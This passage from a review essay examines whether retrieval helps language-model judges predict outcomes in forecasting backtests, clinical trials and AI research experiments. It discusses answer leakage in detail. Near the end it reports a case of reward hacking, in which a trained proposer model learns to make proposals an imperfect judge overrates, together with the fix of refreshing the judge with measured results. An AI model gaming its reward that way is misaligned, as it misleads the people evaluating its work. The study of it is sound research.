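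The questions in a backtest can give away their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest run in 2025 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had settled early in this way. Answers to published tests may also be online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that search agents found the test data with its answers on the website Hugging Face for about 3 percent of questions in three commonly used knowledge tests.

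### Market prices

Prediction-market prices are a less obvious problem. A price from before the forecast date summarises what many traders have already read, though it doesn't reveal the outcome. A judge that finds the price can copy it and appear to have researched the question well. The tenant's judge will have no market price to copy, so a test that allows copying is poor evidence of how well the judge would assess advice.

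Giving both runs the price may understate the gain from search. In *AIA Forecaster*, giving the price to a model without search closed about 42 percent of its gap to the version with search. But search improved the Brier score by 0.028 when both versions had the price and by 0.031 when neither did, so the price and the search results seem to have contributed mostly different information in that test.

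### Screening the results

A stricter method has a second model read each search result and remove those containing information from after the cutoff date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) added such a check to a date filter and found that 1.37 percent of the remaining results still leaked. *AIA Forecaster* estimates about 1.65 percent for its own results.

These rates are per result, but a judge reads many results for each question. Ma and colleagues allowed up to 20. If leaks were spread at random, a judge that read all 20 would have a 24 percent chance of seeing at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because leaks tend to cluster on the same questions. A leak rate per question would be more informative.

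*AIA Forecaster* also tested how much the leaks mattered. Removing every forecast that its leak detector flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But in a hand check of 502 search records, the detector caught 16 leaks and missed 9.

### FABench: a worked example

FABench, the test described in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combines several of these protections. It has 287 yes-or-no questions in nine fields, from finance to weather, and every forecast is dated 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6 percent, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The second quarter had ended by 1 July, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until 13 August.

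The models can search two sources:

- **An archive.** It holds about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all in versions saved before 1 July. Its ranking uses only those documents, so later events can't affect it.
- **The live web.** A reviewing model reads the current text of each page and withholds the whole page if it contains later information or if its timing is unclear. Prediction-market sites are blocked.

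The reviewer sees the forecast date and the page, but not the question or its answer. A reviewer that knew the answer might remove an honest early forecast because it turned out to be right. FABench gives the example of another system's filter, which withheld a prediction of award nominations that was published two days before the announcement.

In the runs that used only the web, the reviewing model withheld 16 percent of about 300,000 pages. The team then had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. Only 14 of the pages that had passed the first review failed the second because of later information. But both reviews would miss any leak that this model can't recognise at all.

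Eight models answered the questions in four settings: without search, with the archive, with the screened web, and with both. FABench reports accuracy as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 50. Because 62 percent of the answers were "yes", a forecaster given this rate in advance would score about 51.5 by answering 0.62 every time.

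| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both | Gain with both | Pages opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
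| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Search improved all eight models in every setting, by an average of 3.4 points with both sources. GPT-6 Astra's improvement corresponds to a fall in Brier score from about 0.209 to 0.173. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the average gain, which is good evidence that leaked web pages don't explain most of it. On the 54 questions with a matching prediction market, the best models were about as accurate as the market prices when they had both sources. Without search, every model was less accurate than the market.

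Search helped on a question about whether South Korea's central bank would leave its interest rate unchanged in July. Without search, the models gave this a probability of 0.60 to 0.83, since the bank had left the rate unchanged many times in a row. Searching turned up a split vote at the previous meeting, hints from the governor and rising inflation. Every model lowered its probability to 0.30 or less, and the bank raised the rate.

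The gain from search correlated strongly with how many pages a model opened (rank correlation 0.83) and only weakly with its accuracy without search (0.24). This doesn't prove that making a model read more would improve its forecasts, because there were only eight models, each controlled how much it read, and the ones that read more may also be better at research. Claude Opus 5.5 opened less than one page per question, but it also had the most recent training data, so search may have given it less new information.

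Despite the average gain, search failed on many questions. Averaged over the models, forecasts on 41 questions went from worse than a constant 0.5 forecast to better when the models searched both sources, but forecasts on 11 went from better to worse. Another 76 stayed worse than 0.5 with or without search. In some of the traced failures, models trusted unofficial reports over newer official ones. The average gain was 6.3 points on technology questions, but the models did slightly worse with search on geopolitics.

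On an earlier set of 232 questions, dated 1 March 2026, two of the three models tested forecast worse with the archive than without search. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lost 1.5 points. Those runs used an older version of the system and allowed at most 20 searches and page reads per question, compared with 100 in the main test. The lower limit may explain part of the difference in results, but the size of the gain depends on the questions and the search system.

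### Recording searches before the outcome

ForecastGym records search results before the outcomes exist, so it doesn't have to reconstruct what was on the web at an earlier date. Tao and colleagues chose 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026 and recorded, every two days for up to two weeks, what four search services returned. After the questions were settled, they had models forecast the outcomes from these recordings, which can't include later pages or reflect a later ranking.

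Without the recorded results, the four main models had Brier scores between 0.258 and 0.300, all worse than always answering 0.5. With Tavily's results, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244. All four improved, but only two of the improvements were statistically clear. The market scored 0.176. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was in both tests, and its gain here works out to 3.9 points on the Brier Index, close to its 4.2-point gain on FABench. The questions and search systems differed, so the match could be a coincidence, but it gives some support to FABench's screening.

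On FABench, each model chose its own searches, so the gain reflects both how well it searched and how well it used the results. In ForecastGym, another model planned the searches and every forecaster read the same recorded results. This makes it easier to compare how models use evidence, but it doesn't measure whether a model could have written better queries. Nearly three quarters of ForecastGym's questions concerned sport or culture, and all closed within two weeks, whereas disputes like the tenant's often take longer.

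FutureSearch, a group that builds forecasting agents, uses a much larger recording. In its test, agents research 2,386 settled questions in a frozen collection of web pages. Freezing the pages makes tests quick and repeatable, but the test's creators have to decide in advance which pages to save.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Even a test with no leaks needs correct outcomes, and language models increasingly supply those too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent look up the outcomes of 1,499 questions. The copies disagreed on 131 (8.7 percent), and a different model settled those. An expert checked a random 100 of the final answers and found four errors. Two answers were reversed, and two questions should have been cancelled because the required data were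 unavailable. The researchers noticed that the Gemini agents tended to accept snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source.

An error rate of a few percent in the recorded outcomes is large compared with the gains in these tests. If 2 percent of outcomes are recorded as their opposites, a judge that predicts every true outcome with certainty will still have a Brier score of 0.02. The total gain from search for GPT-6 Astra was about 0.036.

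Random errors in the recorded outcomes mostly add noise to the comparison, but errors that the judge shares can bias it. Suppose the landlord sues the tenant under a company name. A model that looks up the outcome by searching for the landlord's own name will find no case and record "no". If a searching judge missed the landlord's earlier cases for the same reason and so predicted "no", its wrong prediction would be scored as correct. FABench reduces this risk by naming an official source for each question in advance and keeping the quotation that answers it.

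### The outcome of the action not taken

If the tenant withholds rent, the court record will never show what would have happened if they had kept paying. Comparing them with tenants who did keep paying doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Suppose tenants whose landlords often sue are also more likely to withhold rent, perhaps because those landlords are slower to make repairs. The figures below are invented.

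| Landlord | Withheld rent | Of these, sued | Kept paying | Of these, sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often sues | 80 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Rarely sues | 20 | 2 | 80 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 100 | 2 |

Withholding rent raises a tenant's risk of being sued from 10 to 50 percent in the first group of landlords and from zero to 10 percent in the second, an average increase of 25 percentage points over all 200 tenants. A judge that gives every tenant who withholds rent a 0.42 chance of being sued, and every tenant who pays a 0.02 chance, is perfectly calibrated on these records, but its predictions seem to show an increase of 40 points. The extra 15 points come from the difference between landlords rather than the effect of the advice, and the judge's Brier score doesn't reveal the error.

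Search could help by finding out which landlords often sue, but there may be other differences that no document records. Random assignment accounts for all of them. If a coin toss had decided which tenants withheld rent, about 30 percent of those who withheld it would have been sued, compared with 5 percent of the others. Researchers could check the judge's claim against that 25-point difference. They would still know only the average effect, since each tenant would have just one outcome.

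Nobody is likely to run that experiment on tenants. Randomised comparisons are routine mainly in medicine, so clinical trials can test a judge's predictions about an action's effect.

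## Does retrieval help predict the results of medical treatments?

A randomised trial is much less vague than the tenant's case. Before it starts, the organisers register the treatment (the action), what the other group will get (the comparison), and what they will measure and when. They then assign patients to groups at random, which makes the comparison fair. An outcome judge can read the registered plan and predict the result, and the prediction can be scored once the result is public.

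So far, showing a language model the results of similar past trials has improved its predictions only slightly and unevenly. The gains were larger in one test where the model analyzed how each past trial differed from the new one.

### The questions in CT Open

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, compared language models with and without retrieval on drug trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They used three types of question:

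| Type | What it asks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Did the treatment do significantly better than the comparison? | A clot-dissolving drug injected into the coronary artery, against a placebo | No |
| Comparative Effect | Was the treatment significantly better, significantly worse, or neither? | Side effects of two pneumococcal vaccines within five days | Neither |
| Endpoint | Did the trial, or at least one group in it, meet its endpoint? | Whether either dose of a lung drug delayed flare-ups, hospital stays or death | No |

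An endpoint is a measure chosen in advance, such as five-year survival. Meeting it means showing a statistically significant improvement.

All three types depend on statistical significance, so the judge has to consider the size of the trial as well as the drug. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 60 percent, a trial with 100 people in each group has about a 30 percent chance of finding a significant difference. With 400 in each group, the chance is about 80 percent.

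The winter test set has 605 questions about 314 trials whose results first appeared after 31 January 2025. The summer set has 857 questions about 240 trials whose results first appeared after 31 August 2025. More than three quarters of the questions in each set are Superiority questions.

### Removing trials with known results

A registry may post results years late, after they have already appeared in a press release or at a conference. To prevent leakage, CT Open drops the whole trial if any result was public before the cutoff date, instead of relying on a filter to block individual pages. The process has three steps:

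1. GPT-5.2 searches the web for results of each trial in a pool of more than 10,000. Trials with no results anywhere drop out, which leaves about 2,000.
2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each search for results from before the cutoff. If either finds any, the trial drops out. It also drops out if neither finds results from after the cutoff, since its questions would have no answers.
3. The system runs further queries through the Brave search engine and looks up the trial's registration number in four research databases. GPT-5 checks whether each page is about this exact trial and reports any result. One such page from before the cutoff is enough to remove the trial.

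Wang and colleagues checked the remaining trials against Embase, a subscription database that includes conference abstracts, and found no earlier results. A researcher also spent two to four hours per trial searching for results of 50 randomly chosen trials. The only doubtful case was a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster, and the team removed that trial too.

Another set of model calls worked out the answers from the published results. A physician-scientist checked 100 of these answers and agreed with 99.

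### What each method could use

Without retrieval, the model reads the trial's description, eligibility rules, endpoint and groups, then gives a probability for each answer.

The fixed-search version adds the results of about 15 completed trials on average, chosen for their similarity to the new trial in how the drug works, the design, the endpoint and the patients. When a new trial has no close match, the model is instructed to rely on its own knowledge, which probably makes the average gain from retrieval look smaller.

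In preliminary tests, retrieving animal and observational studies consistently made predictions worse. One likely reason is that many treatments that work in animals fail in people. Observational studies can also mislead in the same way as the comparison between tenants who withheld rent and those who paid.

In the agentic version, the model searches and reads web pages for up to 25 rounds. It must open at least one page after each search, and it keeps only its own summaries. A filter limits it to pages published before the cutoff. Someone could have added a result to an old page later, but the removal process also read the current versions of pages, so it should have caught most such cases.

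The team also trained conventional statistical models on 7,292 older trials. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. These models don't retrieve evidence, but they learn from those trials which features are associated with success.

### Small gains that did not repeat

Wang and colleagues report a score called macro-F1. For each possible answer, precision is how often the judge is right when it gives that answer. Recall is the share of questions with that correct answer for which the judge gives it. F1 combines the two:

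F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, here multiplied by 100. It gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. For example, the correct answer to 66 of the 80 winter Endpoint questions is yes. A judge that always answered yes would be right 82.5 percent of the time, but its F1 would be 0.90 for yes and 0 for no, so its macro-F1 would be only 45.

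In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the same model without retrieval.

| Method | Endpoint, winter | Endpoint, summer | Superiority, winter | Superiority, summer | Comparative, winter | Comparative, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.4 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 51.9 | 54.9 |
| with similar trials | 76.9* | 59.1 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
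| with agentic search | 64.8 | 61.8 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 54.7 | 69.8* |
| GPT-5 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 64.8 |
| with similar trials | 68.0 | 50.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.2 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| with similar trials | 70.4 | 58.7* | 63.4 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 48.4 |
| Random forest | 66.6 | 65.6 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 80.7 | 46.2 |

Similar trials raised the score in 15 of these 18 comparisons, but the median change was only 1.1 points. On Superiority questions, which make up most of the test, no model gained more than 1.4 points.

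The largest gain with retrieval was 8.5 points, for o3-mini on the winter Endpoint questions, but o3-mini got slightly worse on the summer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed on Endpoint questions in winter and gained 5 points in summer. Only 14 of the winter Endpoint questions have the answer no, so a few questions can change the score considerably. Claude's winter scores may also reflect some memorized results, because its training data runs past the winter cutoff.

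Agentic search lowered o3-mini's scores on two of the three winter question types and raised all three in summer. The score on summer Comparative Effect questions rose from 54.9 to 69.8, but there are only 49 of these questions, and the correct answer to 46 is that neither treatment was significantly better. Of the other three, the treatment was better in two and worse in one, and that one question determines a third of the macro-F1. A judge that always answered "neither" would be right 94 percent of the time and have a macro-F1 of 32. The significance test resamples the same 49 questions, so it provides little evidence of how the agent would do on other trials with a real difference.

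Without reading anything, the random forest beat every language model, with or without retrieval, on the summer Endpoint questions and the winter Comparative Effect questions. It was well behind all three models in the table on Superiority. However, logistic regression, an even simpler method, scored 70.9 on the summer Superiority questions, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

All the language models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. CT Open also runs live contests, in which entrants submit predictions before the results exist. The first contest stopped accepting entries on 31 May 2026, and its leaderboard was due in September.

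### Relevant trials, wrong conclusions

Wang and colleagues examined cases in which a model answered correctly without retrieval and incorrectly with it. In most of them, the retrieved trials were relevant, but the model did not properly account for small differences between them and the new trial that affected the result.

In one case, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B had to predict the result of a trial called MIRACLE. It found a comparable trial, MARVEL, and used it as evidence. But MIRACLE enrolled the subgroup of patients that MARVEL had excluded, and the model didn't account for this. The tenant's judge would make a similar mistake if it found a tenant who safely withheld rent but overlooked that this tenant had deposited the money with the court.

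Telling the model to be careful does not fully solve the problem. For the closest matches, the prompt already included an instruction to account for differences in the drug, the patients and the endpoint.

Even so, retrieving similar trials seems to help models with less knowledge. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the winter Endpoint questions from 53.3, not far above guessing, to 68.8, about the level of o3-mini without retrieval. But agentic search lowered the same model's scores on Superiority and Comparative Effect questions in both sets. Qwen2.5-14B and another small model used many of their queries to look for the unpublished result, although the prompt told them not to.

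The o3-mini agent sometimes searched more productively. In one case it came across a website for people with a rare disease, searched it further, and found a patient's blog about taking part in a similar trial. The blog provided useful evidence that a fixed search of completed trials would not have returned.

### Adjusting for one difference at a time

Many of the same researchers then tested a remedy in *DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their method starts from one past trial and turns it into the new trial by changing four things in order: the number of participants, the treatment, the endpoint and the rules on who can take part. After each step, the model predicts how the result would change if everything else stayed the same.

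Suppose a past trial gave 200 people 10 mg of a painkiller, and 48 percent of them felt better after 12 weeks. The new trial will give 400 older people 20 mg and ask them after 24 weeks. With invented predictions, the steps might look like this:

| Change | Predicted share who feel better |
|---|---|
| Past trial's actual result | 48% |
| 400 people instead of 200 | 48% |
| 20 mg instead of 10 mg | 53% |
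| 24 weeks instead of 12 | 46% |
| Older patients | 41% |

The model separately predicts the result for the placebo group, say 33 percent, and then assesses whether the difference would be statistically significant. A gap of 8 points would be significant with 400 people in each group, but not with 200.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 701 yes-or-no questions from the summer set, using up to seven past trials for each group. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

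| Model | No retrieval | Past trials in the prompt | One trial, adjusted | Seven trials, adjusted | One trial, adjusted seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 80.8 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.8 | 71.7 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| o3-mini | 74.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 78.3 | 73.3 |

Putting the past trials in the prompt helped GPT-5 but made the other two models worse. For all three models, adjusting seven different trials and averaging the predictions was significantly better than putting the trials in the prompt. This takes many more model calls, but the extra computing alone does not explain the gain, because adjusting the same trial seven times takes as many calls and scored 3 to 5 points lower.

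Splitting the prediction into steps also made the task easier to learn. The team trained versions of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, to make each kind of adjustment. Together, these models scored 81.2, about the same as GPT-5 with the same method. Gemma scored at most 63.2 when trained to go from a past trial to the new result in a single step.

This is the best evidence that retrieval can substantially help predict treatment outcomes, but it comes from one set of questions and a team testing its own method. The effect also depends heavily on the details. Adding past trials to the prompt lowered o3-mini's score by 3.3 points here but raised its summer Superiority score in CT Open by 0.7.

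### Using retrieval to build a statistical model

Another way to avoid overreacting to one similar trial is to weight the evidence with a statistical model. In *AUTOCT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini proposes features that might predict success, such as the rate of side effects in earlier trials in the same field, and then searches for the value of each feature for every trial in the sample. A conventional model, such as a random forest, learns from past outcomes how to weight the features and predicts the result.

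GPT-4o mini then looks at which features mattered and at a few wrong predictions, and suggests features to add, refine or remove. In one run, it added the side-effect rate and dropped the type of treatment, because nearly all the trials tested drugs. The searches cover PubMed, a database of medical research, and ClinicalTrials.gov. They exclude articles published and trials begun after the trial in question started.

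Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Trial phase | AutoCT | MMFusion, a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| I (mainly safety) | 0.753 | 0.782 |
| II (first signs of benefit) | 0.639 | 0.771 |
| III (large tests of benefit) | 0.702 | 0.741 |

AutoCT did clearly better than guessing, but its scores come from samples of 100 test trials, so each has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The scores are also weak evidence that retrieval helps, because the main results include no version without retrieval, and the date filter cannot remove what GPT-4o mini learned in training about the results of old trials.

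### Does the prediction depend on the treatment?

AutoCT gave one trial of a solution for preventing catheter infections a 0.895 chance of success. The features that contributed most to this prediction were the length of treatment and the number of entry requirements. Features like these can make a prediction accurate even if the model has no information about the treatment itself. But a judge of advice has to compare actions, and if it relied only on such features, it would give the same forecast for a useful drug and a useless one if their trials had the same design.

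To measure this problem, Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, hid the drug. Models predicted the difference between the treatment and comparison groups, for instance in the share of patients who recovered. They did so once with the full plan and once with the name and description of the treatment removed. None of the models could search. Koyun calls the improvement from knowing the treatment interventional skill:

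interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown / squared error with the drug hidden)

A score of 0 means knowing the drug made no difference. The main test covered 878 comparisons from 655 trials. The middle columns give the share of squared error each model removed, compared with always predicting the average difference.

| Model | Drug shown | Drug hidden | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
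|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Statistical model trained on the registry | 21% | 30% | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.05) |

Claude Sonnet 5 kept most of its accuracy when the name of the drug was removed from the trial plan. Some of that accuracy may still have depended on the treatment, because the rest of the plan often hints at it. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the right class of drug from the censored plans 45 percent of the time. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Sonnet 5 reversed the direction of its prediction in 86 percent of cases, as it should. But none of the 878 comparisons came from a trial that was both completed and first reported after Sonnet 5's training cutoff, so some of its accuracy may come from memory.

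Koyun also tested a simple statistical form of retrieval on the 246 comparisons for which the training data contained an earlier trial of the same drug. Koyun took the statistical model's prediction with the drug hidden and corrected it by part of the model's average error on those earlier trials. The correction gave no detectable gain, with an interventional skill of −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.05). Finding a trial of the same drug was not enough to improve the predictions, which fits the failures in CT Open. Unlike the stepwise method, the correction did not consider how the earlier trials differed from the new one.

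The language models were also overconfident. For each result, they gave a range that was supposed to contain it 90 percent of the time, but Sonnet 5's ranges did so only 70 percent of the time. Its predictions were still more accurate where its ranges were narrowest, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points for the narrowest quarter, compared with 9.8 overall. Some of the predictions with narrow ranges may have been easy, such as those about rare side effects, where the difference between the groups is almost always small.

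## Does retrieval help predict which research idea or computer action will work?

A large drug trial can take years, but an AI developer can often test a change to a model within days, and a program that operates a computer can click a button and see the result at once. Researchers can therefore collect many outcomes to score a judge against. A developer can also run an experiment both with and without the change, which avoids the tenant's problem of not seeing what would have happened under the action not taken.

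Predicting outcomes is useful because experiments cost money and some clicks can't be undone. Retrieval has helped most when the documents describe the system in question, such as records of earlier experiments on the same model or a manual for the program on the screen. Research papers about similar ideas have helped less reliably.

### Which of two research ideas will score higher?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Each pair came from one paper that had tested both ideas under the same conditions, on three or four benchmarks on average. The right answer was the idea that won on more benchmarks.

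The test set has 1,585 pairs. At least one idea in each pair appeared after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. The training set has 6,000 pairs from older papers.

No paper from before the cutoff could contain the comparison, because one of the ideas didn't exist yet. The search agent therefore looks for evidence about similar ideas or about the components of the new one. For each query, it retrieves up to 15 papers from before the cutoff and summarises each one, focusing on the query.

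In a test on 600 pairs, the benefit depended on how much of each paper the model received:

| Evidence given to GPT-4.1 | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Abstracts of the retrieved papers | 38.8% |
| Summaries of the whole papers | 53.0% |

When given only abstracts, the model favoured older ideas. Abstracts also tend to omit the details that matter most for a comparison, such as how much each part of a method contributed to its results.

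On the full test set, GPT-4.1 with the search agent was right on 51.9 percent of pairs, and other leading models of the time did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing. When they trained GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 older pairs, with retrieved papers in the input, its accuracy rose to 77.0 percent. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering left its accuracy at about 48 percent.

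### How much came from the papers?

Wen and colleagues don't report how the trained model does without retrieval, so the 77 percent can't be divided between the training and the search. The 11-point gain in the smaller test is also hard to interpret, because of the scoring rule. The team asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right:

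share correct = share answered consistently × share of those that are right

A model that guesses at random each time will be right on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of pairs. If it picks an idea at random but sticks to its choice, it will be right on 50 percent. GPT-4.1's 42 percent without retrieval could mean that it was consistent on 84 percent of pairs and right on half of those, or consistent on 60 percent and right on 70 percent of those. Retrieved papers may have improved its judgment of the ideas, or only made its choices more consistent.

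A model can learn much of this skill without search. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Their best version scored 67.5 percent on Wen and colleagues' test questions under the same scoring rule, with no retrieved papers. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so it may have seen some of the results in training. On newer leaderboards from other fields, none of their trained models scored above 49.1 percent, and GPT-5 scored 46.0 percent without special training. Learning from past outcomes in one field seems to carry over only partly to another.

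Wen and colleagues also compared their full system with human experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system was right on 29 pairs and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22, so the task was very hard for the experts too.

The cleanest test used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, whose results could not have been in any training data or search result. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

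### Relevant papers that don't settle the choice

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested broader research decisions, such as which direction will gain momentum or which of several projects a team should do first. It has 500 tasks, with cutoff dates in late 2025 or at later conference deadlines. Four models answered them without retrieval, with a basic search of an archive of pre-cutoff papers, and as part of three more elaborate research agents. The main score, from 0 to 1, measures how well an answer matches what researchers later did.

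| Method | Average match with later research |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.617 |
| Basic retrieval | 0.622 |
| Research agents | 0.639 |

These gains are small and vary by model and task. On the project-ranking tasks, one agent raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.449 to 0.646 but lowered Gemini 3's from 0.554 to 0.528. The score is also an imperfect measure of whether an idea works, since many researchers can pursue a direction that later fails.

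Tian and colleagues examined the weakest answers from basic retrieval and found that the retrieved text was often on topic, but the model had not connected it to the decision. One research agent's answer scored only 0.2 despite strong support in the retrieved papers. It ranked the testing of embodied AI (systems that act in a physical or simulated world) last because the tools for it were immature. The reference answer ranked it first for much the same reason, since the lack of good tests was holding the field back. The papers showed that good tests were lacking, but not whether a team should avoid the problem or work on it.

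Adding a check between gathering the evidence and making the decision helped somewhat. For example, when the task was to find what was holding a field back, the agent had to separate causes from symptoms before choosing an answer. Across all the tasks in this experiment, such checks raised the match with later research by 0.028, slightly more than the average gain from using an agent at all.

Retrieval made the answers more persuasive by a larger margin than it made them more accurate. The research agents' answers scored 0.050 higher than unaided ones on a 0-to-1 measure of persuasiveness, estimated from human ratings with a statistical model, but only 0.022 higher on agreement with later research. People who check a searching judge by reading its explanations could therefore overestimate how much the search helped.

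### Records of past experiments

Papers are written for other readers and purposes, and they mostly describe methods that worked. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge more specific evidence. They collected 2,653 records of experiments on nine AI systems. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each record describes the system, the change the researchers made (such as a different learning rate or a new model architecture) and how much better or worse the system became.

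The judge, Claude Opus 5, predicted the effect of changes it had not seen, both with and without records of other changes to the same system. It could not search. The researchers put the records directly into its prompt, so the test measures what a judge could gain if a search had already found the right records.

Wang and colleagues measured how well the judge ranked the changes with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predicted and true orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n changes without ties, where d is the difference between a change's predicted and true rank,

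rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five changes:

| Change | True rank | Predicted without records | Predicted with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Without records, the squared differences add up to 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. With records, they add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. The real improvement was similar, with the average correlation across five systems rising from 0.506 to 0.774.

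| What the experiments tried to improve | Past records | Changes to predict | Without records | With records | Better of two simple statistical methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| A diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Training for mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Training for coding | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
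| Speed of a finished model | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The statistical methods used the same records, so the language model was doing more than averaging the results of similar changes.

Records also helped more than a better model or more reasoning. On OLMo3-100M, the correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so even the lowest correlation with records was higher than the best without. Without records, raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while with records it reached 0.89 at the lowest effort.

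Better rankings helped the judge choose which changes to try. When it picked three out of 16, the gap between the best change available and the best one it picked shrank by an average of 58 percent. Predicting the effects of all 16 cost about $6, compared with roughly $127 to run one typical experiment.

### Records from a different system

A judge will often have no records from the system in question. To test this case, Wang and colleagues predicted changes to each of five language models using 244 records from the other four. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, a much smaller gain than records from the same system gave. The improvement was statistically clear for three of the five models.

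The simpler of the two statistical methods, which copies the results of the most similar past changes, did much worse than the unaided judge, with an average correlation of 0.36. For example, it predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, would improve the model Nanochat by 0.018, because similar changes had mostly improved the other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036, close to the 0.035 that Claude Opus 5 had predicted without any records. The models in CT Open made the same kind of mistake with similar drug trials.

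### When new proposals outgrow the records

Records can also become less useful as the proposals change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements, using a similar judge as the reward. The judge was GPT-6 Sol with 100 experimental records in its prompt. To check the judge, they ran some of the proposals and measured how often it had correctly predicted the better of two.

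The judge's accuracy fell from 72 percent early in training to 37 percent by the end, which is worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals that the judge overrated, which is the reward hacking described earlier. For example, the judge wrongly expected a certain change to Nanochat's training to help, and the share of the proposer's Nanochat suggestions that used this change rose from 30 to 79 percent.

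The remedy was to stop periodically, run the proposals that the judge rated highest, and add the measured results to its records. With these updates, the judge's accuracy stayed between 61 and 69 percent, and the share of suggestions with the harmful Nanochat change fell to 8 percent. When the same number of experiments was run on randomly chosen proposals instead, the average real gain of the final proposals was about a third smaller.

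A judge of advice could have the same problem. If a developer used it to train an adviser and never updated the judge's archive, the adviser would drift toward advice that the archive doesn't cover.

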